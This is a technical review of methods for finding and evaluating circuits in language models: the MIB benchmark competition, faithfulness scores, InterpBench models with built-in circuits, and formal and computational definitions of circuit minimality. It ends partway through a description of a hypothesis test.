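BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, organised a competition on MIB in 2025. According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), participants could upload either a score for every edge or nine finished circuits, one for each size limit below 100%. The organisers tested the circuits on the private prompts. They allowed two submissions a week, which limited how far a team could tune its method to those prompts.

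Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track: Nikankin and colleagues; Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025); and Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues. The table gives CMD first and CPR second for the three combinations that most methods cover.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits (CMD only) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
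| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| Mondorf and colleagues: average of the three methods above | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| Mondorf and colleagues: Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
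| Mondorf and colleagues: average of all four | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Nikankin and colleagues: better edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| Brunello and colleagues: scores for whole paths | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | CPR 0.45 |

Among the methods Mueller and colleagues tested themselves, EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average. Patching every edge individually was excellent for IOI in GPT-2 small but poor in Qwen-2.5, although it measures each edge's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few prompts because the method is so slow. They add that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together.

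The ablation used for discovery also made a large difference. EAP had a CMD of 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2 small when it used counterfactual activations and 0.29 when it used mean activations. The benchmark tests with counterfactual activations, so this is weak evidence about which ablation is better in general.

Brunello and colleagues' method scores whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. It did about as well as the other entries for IOI in GPT-2 small, but much worse than most in Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues, who organised the competition, saw no clear winner because the best method depends on the score used to compare them.

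### What averaging the scores added

Mondorf and colleagues reasoned that each method may favour different parts of the model, so averaging their scores could cancel some of the errors. They also tried taking the minimum or maximum of the scores, which roughly corresponds to the intersection or union of the circuits, but the average worked best.

Averaging the three attribution methods raised the CPR for IOI in both models, even though EAP alone had scored only 0.26 in Qwen-2.5. But on the colour questions, the average scored 0.79, well below the 1.16 that EAP-IG scored with blended inputs.

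Edge Pruning's masks lie between 0 and 1, so they show how important an edge is but not whether it helps or hurts. When Mondorf and colleagues combined EAP-IG with Edge Pruning, they restored the signs either from the original EAP-IG scores or from the gradient with respect to the mask. This gave a much higher CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small, but practically no gain in Qwen-2.5.

The fairest baseline for these entries is EAP-IG on the same private prompts. Arad and colleagues say all the scores in their tables are for the private prompts, but Mondorf and colleagues list the same EAP-IG scores as public and give separate private ones.

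| Method, private prompts | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.73 | 0.05 / 1.15 | 0.03 / 1.59 |
| Average of all four methods | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 | 0.03 / 1.83 |

The combined method improved CPR but not the average CMD, and its CMD was slightly worse for IOI in both models. The tuning may have contributed, because Mondorf and colleagues chose the settings for Edge Pruning by minimising CMD minus CPR on the validation prompts. Good methods differ by several tenths in CPR but only by hundredths in CMD, so CPR mostly determines this difference.

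### What better edge selection added

Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scoring but changed how they built a circuit from the scores. They filtered out edges whose scores had inconsistent signs, reserved part of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and replaced greedy search with integer linear programming.

For the filter, they drew ten samples of the training prompts with replacement and computed every edge's score on each sample. In GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges had a positive score on some samples and a negative one on others for IOI. With $\mu$ for an edge's mean score across the samples and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, they kept the edge if the interval

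$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{10}}$$

lay entirely on one side of a threshold. They describe this as a 95% confidence interval, but it is too narrow for that. In a bootstrap, $\sigma$ is already an estimate of the uncertainty in the score, so dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the edge look about three times as certain as it is. An edge with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 gets an interval from 0.8 to 3.2 and passes a threshold of zero. Without the division, the interval would run from −1.9 to 5.9, and the edge would fail.

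On the validation prompts, the filter improved CPR in all six combinations that Nikankin and colleagues tested. Its effect on CMD was much less reliable.

| Combination | CPR without filter | CPR with filter | CMD without filter | CMD with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
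| Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Colour questions, Gemma-2 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

This may be because an edge whose effect changes sign between samples can still matter to the full model. A circuit without such edges may do the task well but cannot match the model closely. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used the filter for CPR and reserved a share of positive edges for CMD, and they combined each with integer programming.

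Integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but the circuits were not much more faithful. On the public test prompts, integer programming with a reserved share of positive edges improved CMD in four of the six combinations, by at most 0.003, and worsened it in the other two. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the edge scores are too inaccurate for a better search to help much. Integer programming also becomes slow as the number of edges grows, and the best share of positive edges has to be tuned for each model and task.

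The team's largest failure in the competition was on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG. Its CPR was slightly better than EAP-IG's.

### How much a small difference means

Many score differences in the competition are no larger than the changes from testing on other prompts. With greedy search, Nikankin and colleagues' version of EAP-IG scored a CPR of 2.93 on the validation prompts for IOI in GPT-2 small, but 2.49 on the public test prompts. On the colour questions in Qwen-2.5, its CMD changed from 0.14 to 0.18. The colour questions are the least reliable part of the benchmark because each test set has only 50 of them.

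Differences in implementation can matter as much. The public CPR of 2.49 is 0.64 higher than the 1.85 that Mueller and colleagues' own version of EAP-IG scored on the same model and task. That gap is larger than the 0.54 by which the best entry beat EAP-IG on the private prompts. Mondorf and colleagues also could not reproduce the published baselines exactly. A new method should therefore be compared with a baseline run in the same code, ideally on several training samples.

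The CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small no longer separates the better methods. Every method in the competition table except the random circuits scored 0.02 or 0.03. The science questions leave more room for improvement, since the best CMD for the hard questions in Llama-3.1 was 0.18.

Arad and colleagues did not compare how much compute the methods need. This matters for the best combined entry, which requires three attribution methods and 1,000 steps of mask training.

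### Scores published since the competition

Arad and colleagues kept the leaderboard open after the competition, and researchers have also published scores in their own papers. Arora and colleagues tested RelP on Llama-3.1, using circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks instead of the neurons they recommend. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. This is good evidence that its edge scores are useful for whole circuits as well as for predicting single patches.

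*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CMD and CPR scores similar to those of EAP and EAP-IG across three tasks and four model families. Its IOI and colour-question prompts come from MIB, but its prompts for the third task do not, so only some of its scores can be compared with the benchmark's.

BlackboxNLP announced a Reproducibility Challenge for its 2026 workshop. It invites participants to test published language-processing findings against stronger baselines, including random and trivial ones, and to check whether the findings generalise to other datasets and settings.

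### From a method's rank to one circuit

A high rank is a good reason to try a method first, because it means that circuits built from the method's edge scores are faithful across a range of sizes on held-out prompts. Mueller and colleagues intended the scores to compare methods rather than to judge individual circuits.

Someone who wants to explain IOI with 1% of the edges needs to know how faithful the circuit of that size is. The faithfulness curve shows this directly, while the circuit contributes less than 1% of the method's score. The selection rule also matters, because a circuit that contributes to a high CPR may do the task far better than the full model.

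Even a perfect CMD would not show that a circuit is complete, because one of two identical circuits can match the full model on its own. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automated completeness score for the four ordinary language models, and they included a fifth model with a known circuit partly for this reason. They chose not to score the complement (the model with the circuit ablated), because ablating only part of a circuit can make the model fail.

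MIB also doesn't measure how well a circuit is understood. A circuit that contains head 9.9 gets the same score whether or not anyone knows that this head copies names. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB evaluates only where a circuit is, and proposes a separate benchmark for explaining what the circuit's components do.

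## Checking whether the faithfulness score ranks circuits correctly

CPR and CMD both summarise faithfulness scores, so a method's rank on the benchmark means little if a wrong circuit can score higher than the right one. To check whether this happens, researchers need a model whose right circuit they already know. Many have used the published IOI circuit, and *S^3martCirc* (2026) still treats it as the ground truth, but the evidence for that circuit is incomplete. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) patched single units of GPT-2 small and found that some units outside the published circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Patching the first MLP block, which the circuit leaves out, made the answer wrong 99.9% of the time.

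### Building a circuit into a model

The alternative is to build a model with a known circuit. Tracr is a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Each step of the program becomes an attention head or an MLP block, so the circuit follows from the program. However, these models are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, so a discovery method that works on them may fail on a trained model.

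Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to contain the circuits of compiled ones. Their training procedure combines four steps.

1. Pair each unit of the compiled circuit with a unit in the same layer of the new model.
2. Patch a paired unit in both models with its value from another input, and train the new model to give the same output as the compiled one.
3. Patch a unit of the new model that has no partner, and train the model to give the right answer anyway.
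4. Train the model on ordinary inputs without patches.

Step 3 is their addition to an older technique. It penalises the new model when units outside the intended circuit affect its answer. Suppose the intended circuit is a single unit A that computes 3x + 2, and the new model adds the outputs of three units, A (3x + 2), B (x) and C (−x). The model's answers are right, and patching A changes them exactly as it should, because B and C cancel out. But patching B alone also changes the answer, so B takes part in the computation although the intended circuit omits it.

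The InterpBench collection has 86 such models. One contains a simplified IOI circuit with a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover head, and the other 85 come from compiled programs.

Even a built-in circuit can score badly on a faithfulness test. Step 3 uses activations from other inputs, so a unit outside the circuit can contribute a constant, much like the neurons Yavuz found. Zero ablation removes this constant. In one of the models, zeroing the median unit outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time.

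Ablating all the outside units together causes further damage, since the training patched them one at a time. With mean ablation, the built-in circuits of two models kept about 96% accuracy, but a third kept only 63%. A fourth fell to 0%, partly because the test was strict. That model outputs a number, and most of its answers were off by 0.1 to 0.5. These circuits are therefore a good reference for resampling, but a less good one for other types of ablation.

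### Measuring how many edges a method recovers

With a built-in circuit, researchers can check directly whether a method gives the circuit's edges the highest scores. They usually measure this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, they lower the score threshold and plot the share of circuit edges that pass against the share of other edges that do.

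The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a random edge from the circuit scores higher than a random edge from outside it. Suppose two circuit edges score 9 and 4, and three other edges score 6, 2 and 1. The circuit edge has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

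AUROC falls when a method misses part of the circuit, so it also reflects completeness. But a high AUROC does not guarantee a good small circuit. For example, a network might have 1,000 edges, 10 of which form the circuit. A method that ranks 20 wrong edges first, then the 10 right ones, then the rest would have an AUROC of 970/990, or about 0.98, even though its top 10 edges are all wrong.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of their models. ACDC recovered edges significantly better than EAP and two mask methods, but not significantly better than EAP-IG. Earlier tests, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had shown no clear difference between ACDC and one of those mask methods. The new ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the circuits into the models. They noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the models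 until every patch gave the expected result. Small gradients would put EAP and the mask methods at a disadvantage.

### A different ranking on the known circuit

MIB includes one model of this type, with six layers of four heads and a simplified IOI circuit. The table compares AUROC on this model with the average CMD on the benchmark's eleven combinations of ordinary models and tasks, calculated from Arad and colleagues' published results. A lower CMD is better.

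| Method | AUROC, built-in circuit | Average CMD, ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| EAP, mean activations | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.09 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs has the best average CMD but the lowest AUROC of the four methods. EAP with mean activations recovers more of the known circuit, although its CMD is worse on ten of the eleven combinations. The contrast between CMD and AUROC is larger for other methods. Mueller and colleagues found that patching every edge individually had an AUROC of 0.28, well below chance, even though it had the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small. Information flow routes, which scores edges by activation similarity without patching, matched EAP-IG's AUROC of 0.71 but had a CMD for IOI between 0.28 and 0.84,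 depending on the model.

This is weak evidence that faithfulness ranks methods wrongly. The two columns come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues report no CMD for the model with the built-in circuit. EAP-IG may work less well on that model than on the others, and CMD favours methods that use counterfactual activations.

Chance can also affect the results when there is only one small model. Random scores should average an AUROC of 0.5 but got 0.44, a deviation almost as large as the gap between 0.78 and 0.71. None of the competition entries has an AUROC, so we don't know whether the methods with the best CPR are also the best at recovering the built-in circuit.

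### Comparing circuits of equal size

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* reports a more direct check, which applies two measures to the same circuits on 14 tasks. Ten tasks use InterpBench models. The other four have published circuits that were found by hand in language models: IOI, Greater-Than (completing a sentence with a later year), completing Python documentation, and predicting the letters of an acronym. The researchers compared only circuits of the same size, so no circuit could score higher by including more edges.

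For each circuit $S$ of a model $M$, they calculated

$$F(S) = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big), \qquad Q(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_S(x)=\hat y_M(x)\big].$$

The faithfulness score $F$ uses the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's full output distributions on the validation prompts $V$, and it is highest when the distributions are identical. $Q$ is the share of separate test prompts $T$ on which the circuit gives the same top answer as the model, even when that answer is wrong. For Greater-Than, $Q$ is instead the share of answers that name a later year. The researchers varied the ablation for $F$ but always used resampling for $Q$. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the lower $Q$ has the higher $F$.

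Their first experiment used no discovery method. They took each published or built-in circuit, removed some of its edges at random and added the same number from outside it. For acronyms, they exchanged whole heads. The replacements ranged from a single edge to 75% of the circuit. The table shows how many pairs of edited circuits the faithfulness score misranked.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
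|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score under zero ablation had the higher $Q$ in fewer than half of the pairs. In the misranked pairs, its $Q$ was on average 26 percentage points lower than the other circuit's.

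Researchers built a circuit into each InterpBench model, so edited circuits can be compared with it. $F$ contradicted $Q$ in 50 of 1,769 such comparisons under resampling and in 539 under zero ablation. In those 50, the difference in $Q$ was always below five points. In the worst model, the built-in circuit gave the model's answer 99.9% of the time, while 30 circuits with three quarters of the edges replaced gave it only 11% of the time on average. All 30 had a higher $F$ than the built-in circuit under zero ablation, but none did under resampling.

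### Circuits from real discovery methods

The second experiment used EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which trains a mask over the edges. The researchers ran each method 30 times per task on different samples of 100 prompts, then compared the distinct circuits that the same method returned for the same task. These are the misranking rates for the four language-model tasks.

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
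|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Under resampling, replacing KL divergence with a logit difference only lowered the overall rate from 18.0% to 16.4%. Agreement between several formulas isn't a safeguard either, because KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all gave the better score to the circuit with the lower $Q$ in 8.5% of comparisons across the three types of ablation.

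The rates are higher than for the edited circuits, but this doesn't mean the score is less reliable for real circuits. Many edited circuits were badly damaged and so easy to tell apart, while repeated runs of a good method return circuits of similar quality. For example, EAP-IG's circuits for Greater-Than had an average $Q$ of 99.7%, which left little difference for any score to detect.

### Inputs that never occur in the intact model

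The paper attributes the misrankings to what it calls context distortion. Units inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and ablation has replaced those signals. A head in the IOI circuit may receive one input from the sentence about Mary and John and another from a sentence about Dan and David, a combination that no single prompt would produce. Such inputs can affect two circuits differently, so one may score higher only because the inputs disrupt it less.

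To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment. The two circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 points in $Q$ and were misranked on both the validation and test prompts. The researchers then restored part of the original context.

1. Run the intact model on the same prompt and store its activations.
2. Group the edges outside the circuit by the unit that receives them, and choose 80% of these groups at random.
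3. Run both circuits again, with the intact model's signals on the chosen edges and the usual replacements on the rest.
4. Check whether the circuit with the higher original $Q$ now has the higher $F$. If so, check the same restoration on the test prompts.
5. Make ten attempts, then repeat the search with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups.

At least one restoration reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts in 96 of the 100 cases. Restoring 5% of the groups was enough in 60 cases, and typically meant restoring 17 edges into a single unit.

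This shows that a few outside signals can determine which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence that distorted inputs caused the misrankings, because the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and the researchers ran no matched random controls. If a random change reversed a close ranking one time in five, at least one of ten independent attempts would reverse it 89% of the time. A useful control would apply the same restorations to pairs that $F$ had ranked correctly and count how often they became misranked. The paper acknowledges that restored signals can also supply information that the circuit would not compute by itself.

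The standard of comparison, $Q$, is also imperfect because it comes from circuits running under resampling, where their units receive unnatural inputs. When $F$ also uses resampling, the circuits run in the same kind of distorted context for both measures, so distortion alone cannot explain why the two disagree.

### What a disagreement with Q means

One reason for disagreement is that $Q$ counts only the top answer. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 55% and "John" 45%, and we compare two invented circuits.

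| | "Mary" | "John" | Same top answer as the model? | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 95% | 5% | Yes | 0.69 |
| Circuit B | 48% | 52% | No | 0.01 |

Circuit B reproduces the model's uncertainty almost perfectly, while circuit A is far too confident. On this prompt, A scores higher on $Q$ and B scores higher on $F$. B is the better circuit for explaining how the model weighs the two names, so $F$ gives the better ranking for that purpose.

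Many of the disagreements are also tiny. The test used 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations each, so for IOI one changed answer moves $Q$ by 0.33 points. The next table covers all pairs of discovered circuits for the four language-model tasks.

| Ablation used for $F$ | Misranked pairs | Median difference in $Q$ among them | Pairs misranked by at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
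| Resampling | 18.0% | 0.67 points | 0.7% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 1.00 points | 2.6% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 1.67 points | 9.5% |

Under resampling, the median difference is two answers out of 300, which another sample of prompts could easily reverse. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by five points or more. The increase under mean and zero ablation is too large to explain by the choice of prompts, but part of it arises because $Q$ uses resampling, which gives an advantage to a score that also uses resampling.

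A higher $Q$ also does not show that a circuit contains the right mechanism. In all ten InterpBench models, EAP-IG's circuits had an average $Q$ at least as high as the built-in circuit's. At most one of the 25 to 30 distinct circuits for each model can be identical to the built-in one, so $Q$ cannot identify it. The differences may not matter, because the reference circuits in this study include every outgoing edge of each built-in unit, which expanded the largest from 30 listed edges to 587. EAP-IG may have found the important edges and differed only in the others.

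Under resampling, the faithfulness score reliably separates circuits that differ a lot in how well they reproduce the model's answers, but it is a poor basis for choosing among several runs of a good method. A ranking based on zero ablation should be confirmed with another type of ablation, because zero ablation ranked badly damaged circuits above a built-in one. The study provides weaker evidence about MIB's ranking of methods, because it only compared discovered circuits from the same method and MIB averages over many circuit sizes. Testing that ranking would require computing CMD and AUROC for every method on a larger set of models with built-in circuits.

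## Testing whether a circuit is minimal

A circuit can get a high faithfulness score just by being large. The full network, for example, is perfectly faithful to itself but explains nothing. Researchers therefore prefer minimal circuits, which have no unnecessary parts. "Minimal" has at least five meanings, and some are much harder to check than others.

### Five meanings of "minimal"

In comparisons of methods, "minimal" often means only that one method's circuit has fewer edges than another's at similar faithfulness. A still smaller circuit may exist that neither method found. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four stricter meanings. Each assumes a pass/fail test, such as whether the circuit's logit difference is within 10% of the full model's.

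| Term | Requirement, in addition to passing the test |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the circuit's units makes it fail |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit makes it fail |
| Subset-minimal | None of the circuit's proper subsets passes |
| Smallest | No other circuit with fewer units passes |

For example, a model with three units, A, B and C, might need either A or both B and C to do a task.

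| Circuit | Passes? | Kind of minimality |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | Yes | None, since any one unit can go |
| {A, B} | Yes | Quasi-minimal, since it needs A but not B |
| {A, C} | Yes | Quasi-minimal, since it needs A but not C |
| {B, C} | Yes | Subset-minimal |
| {A} | Yes | Subset-minimal and smallest |
| {B}, {C} or no units | No | – |

Removing any one unit from the full model has no effect, much as backup heads compensate when a name mover head is removed from the IOI circuit. An experimenter who finds {B, C} can show that this circuit needs both units, but the smallest circuit has only one.

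Locally minimal and subset-minimal circuits are the same in this example, but they can differ if units cancel each other. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that adds the outputs of three units, which for inputs between 0 and 1 are $x$, $-x$ and $x$. The sum is $x$. Removing any one unit changes it to 0 or $2x$, so all three seem indispensable, but removing the first two together leaves the sum unchanged.

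A test is monotone if adding units to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Under a monotone test, a locally minimal circuit has no smaller subset that passes. If it had one, the experimenter could add back all but one of the missing units, and the result would still pass. That last unit could therefore be removed from the full circuit on its own, so the circuit would not be locally minimal.

Common faithfulness tests are not monotone, so adding heads to a circuit that passes can make it fail. Suppose an IOI circuit passes if its logit difference is within 0.2 of the full model's. Wang and colleagues' 13-head baseline passes with a gap of 0.1, but their 26-head circuit, which contains all 13 of those heads, fails with a gap of 0.46.

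### Breaking sets and hitting sets

Another way to study minimality is to look for breaking sets, which are sets of units whose removal makes the full model fail. In the example, these are {A, B}, {A, C} and the whole model.

If the test is monotone, every passing circuit must contain at least one unit from every breaking set. For example, a circuit with no unit from {A, B} would have to work with C alone. A hitting set of a list of sets is a set that contains at least one member of each. The smallest hitting set of {A, B} and {A, C} is {A}, which is also the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that, for any monotone test, a smallest hitting set of all the breaking sets is a smallest circuit.

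Even an incomplete list of breaking sets gives a lower bound on circuit size. If an experimenter finds five breaking sets, no two of which share a unit, every passing circuit needs at least five units. If the experimenter already has a passing circuit of five units, they then know that it is one of the smallest without testing the others.

The smallest hitting set of an incomplete list may not be a working circuit. If the list contains only {A, B}, then {B} is a hitting set, but it fails the test. The failure shows that removing everything except B breaks the model, so {A, C} is another breaking set. Once {A, C} is on the list, the only hitting set of one unit is {A}, and it passes.

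### Four search procedures

Hadad and colleagues analyse four ways to search for a minimal circuit.

**Binary search** puts the units in some order and removes the first half. If the remaining units pass, it removes more, and if they fail, it removes fewer. It stops when it finds a unit whose removal turns a pass into a failure. With the order B, A, C, the search finds that the circuit passes without B but fails without both B and A. It returns {A, C}, which would fail without A but still pass without C.

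A single pass tries removing each unit once and keeps each removal if the remaining circuit still passes. It returns {B, C} if it starts with A, and {A} if it starts with B or C. Both results are subset-minimal, so whether the search finds the smallest circuit depends only on the order of removal.

**Repeated passes** continue until no single removal is possible.

**The hitting-set search** tests every set of one unit, then every set of two, and so on, to find those that break the model. After testing each size, it computes a smallest hitting set and checks whether that set passes.

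The next table gives the number of tests for a network of 31 units and for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. Each test may require running the model on many prompts.

| Procedure | Guarantee | Tests, 31 units | Tests, 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | 5 | 15 |
| Single pass | Subset-minimal if the test is monotone | 31 | 32,491 |
| Repeated passes | Locally minimal | Up to 496 | Up to 528 million |
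| Hitting sets, from breaking sets of up to three | Lower bound if the test is monotone, and sometimes a smallest circuit | About 5,000 at most | About 5.7 trillion at most |

ACDC resembles the single pass, but the guarantee does not cover it. ACDC limits the damage from each deletion but not the total, so many small losses can add up.

### Guarantees for whole regions of inputs

Faithfulness tests normally use a finite sample of prompts and replacement activations. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit's output stays close to the model's for every input in a continuous region. They use a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's outputs without trying the inputs one by one.

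1. Join the network and the circuit into one larger network that reads a single input and outputs both sets of logits.
2. Specify the region, for example all images that differ from a given image by at most 0.01 in each pixel.
3. Ask the verifier to prove that the logit for the right answer never differs by more than a set tolerance.

They can also certify a circuit for a range of replacement activations. The ablated units then take the activations they have when the full network runs on a second input, and the proof must hold for every second input in the region.

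The experiments used four small image networks. The units were neurons in the digit network and filters (which detect patterns in an image) in the other three. The table shows the average size of the certified circuits and the average time to find one with a single pass.

| Task | Units in the network | Circuit certified for a range of inputs | Circuit certified for a range of replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
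| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 6.8 units, 3 minutes | 5.4 units, 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 15.8 units, 10 minutes | 17.0 units, 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 29.6 units, 17 minutes | 34.3 units, 48 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 19.2 units, 50 minutes | 65.6 units, 90 minutes |

An ordinary search with sampled inputs took less than a second and found circuits of similar size, but only 10% to 47% of them, depending on the task, stayed within the tolerance over the whole range of inputs. Of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation, 33% to 63% stayed within the tolerance over the range of replacements. The certified circuits necessarily all passed, because the search kept only removals that the verifier could certify.

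Some certified circuits are large. For the photographs, a circuit certified for a range of replacements contains about nine tenths of the filters. Circuit size also depends heavily on how strict the test is. In the digit network, raising the allowed change per pixel from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the average circuit from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. Relaxing the tolerance from 0.5 to 3 logits reduced the average from 22.0 to 12.3. A claim that a circuit is minimal therefore means little without the thresholds used in the test.

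Hadad and colleagues also prove that a test is monotone under two conditions. First, it must cover a range of inputs and a range of replacements at least as wide. Second, any mixture of activations from different inputs in the wider range must be one that a single input could produce. Such a test already covers the case where an ablated unit has its normal value, so adding that unit to the circuit only removes cases to check.

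The second condition is hard to meet because ablation in a language model often creates mixtures that no single prompt would produce. If the condition isn't met, a single pass may still find a subset-minimal circuit, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The minimality experiments used only the digit network, in 50 runs of one image each. The lower bound came from breaking sets of up to three neurons. In some runs, the single pass found a circuit the same size as this bound. If the test is monotone, this proves that no smaller circuit exists. Binary search was the fastest but found larger circuits, and the hitting-set search was the slowest. Each circuit explains the network's response to one image and slight variations of it, which is a much narrower behaviour than IOI. Hadad and colleagues note that transformers remain a major challenge for verifiers.

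### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

The main obstacle is the number of possible circuits, and it would remain even with faster verifiers. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard the search is in multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a unit and setting removed neurons to zero.

It is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output on one input. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. If the circuit must work on all possible inputs, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. Restricting the search to networks with few layers does not make it tractable.

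Approximating the smallest circuit is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest possible size, or as close to that size in percentage terms as the user likes. They also ruled out several kinds of algorithm that are only probably correct or probably fast. All these results rest on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

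Finding a small breaking set, meaning a set of neurons that overlaps with every working circuit, is also NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues call such a set a necessary circuit.

Adolfi and colleagues introduced quasi-minimal circuits to this field, and binary search finds them easily. They argue that ACDC is suited to finding such circuits. This would explain why ACDC's circuits can contain many unnecessary parts and vary so much between tasks and settings. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size. The single pass finds one efficiently when the test is monotone and takes little compute.

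These results concern the worst case, and trained networks could be easier. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this, given the mixed results of existing methods. But they note that, for a single input, researchers can translate the search into a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist. Hadad and colleagues used a solver of this kind to compute hitting sets, which is also NP-hard.

Another check is to remove every subset of a small group of neurons in turn and test whether the behaviour persists after each removal. This remains feasible in large networks because the number of subsets doubles with each neuron added to the group but does not depend on the size of the rest of the network.

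### What the IOI circuit's minimality test established

In Wang and colleagues' minimality test, removing a head only has to make a difference after some set $K$ of other heads has been removed. They usually chose the other heads in the same class as $K$. The table gives four examples, measured within the circuit.

| Head | Heads removed first | Logit difference before removing the head | After |
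|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5, induction | The other three induction heads | 2.12 | 0.97 |
| 7.3, S-inhibition | The other three S-inhibition heads | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 5.8, induction | Both negative name movers | 4.07 | 3.83 |
| 9.6, name mover | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 |

The test doesn't account for the direction of the change, so passing shows that a head has some effect, but not that it helps. Head 9.6, for example, passes even though removing it increased the logit difference. A head also needs only one suitable set $K$ to pass, so trying more sets makes it more likely to pass. The smallest effects were about 1% of the original logit difference, and Wang and colleagues had no reference level for judging whether that is large.

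In the example "A or (B and C)", all three units would pass, even though A alone can do the task. B and C each matter once A is removed, and A matters once B is removed. Wang and colleagues deliberately allowed this because they also required completeness. The complete circuit for this model is {A, B, C}, which cannot be subset-minimal. Researchers therefore have to decide whether they want all the parts that contribute to a behaviour or just enough parts to produce it.

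### Comparing edges with random additions

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) supplied the missing reference level with a minimality test that compares each edge in a circuit with edges that are probably useless.

1. Remove one edge from the circuit and measure the average change in the task score.
2. Inflate the original circuit by adding a random path from input to output, with at least one new edge.
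3. Remove one of the new edges from the inflated circuit and measure the change again.
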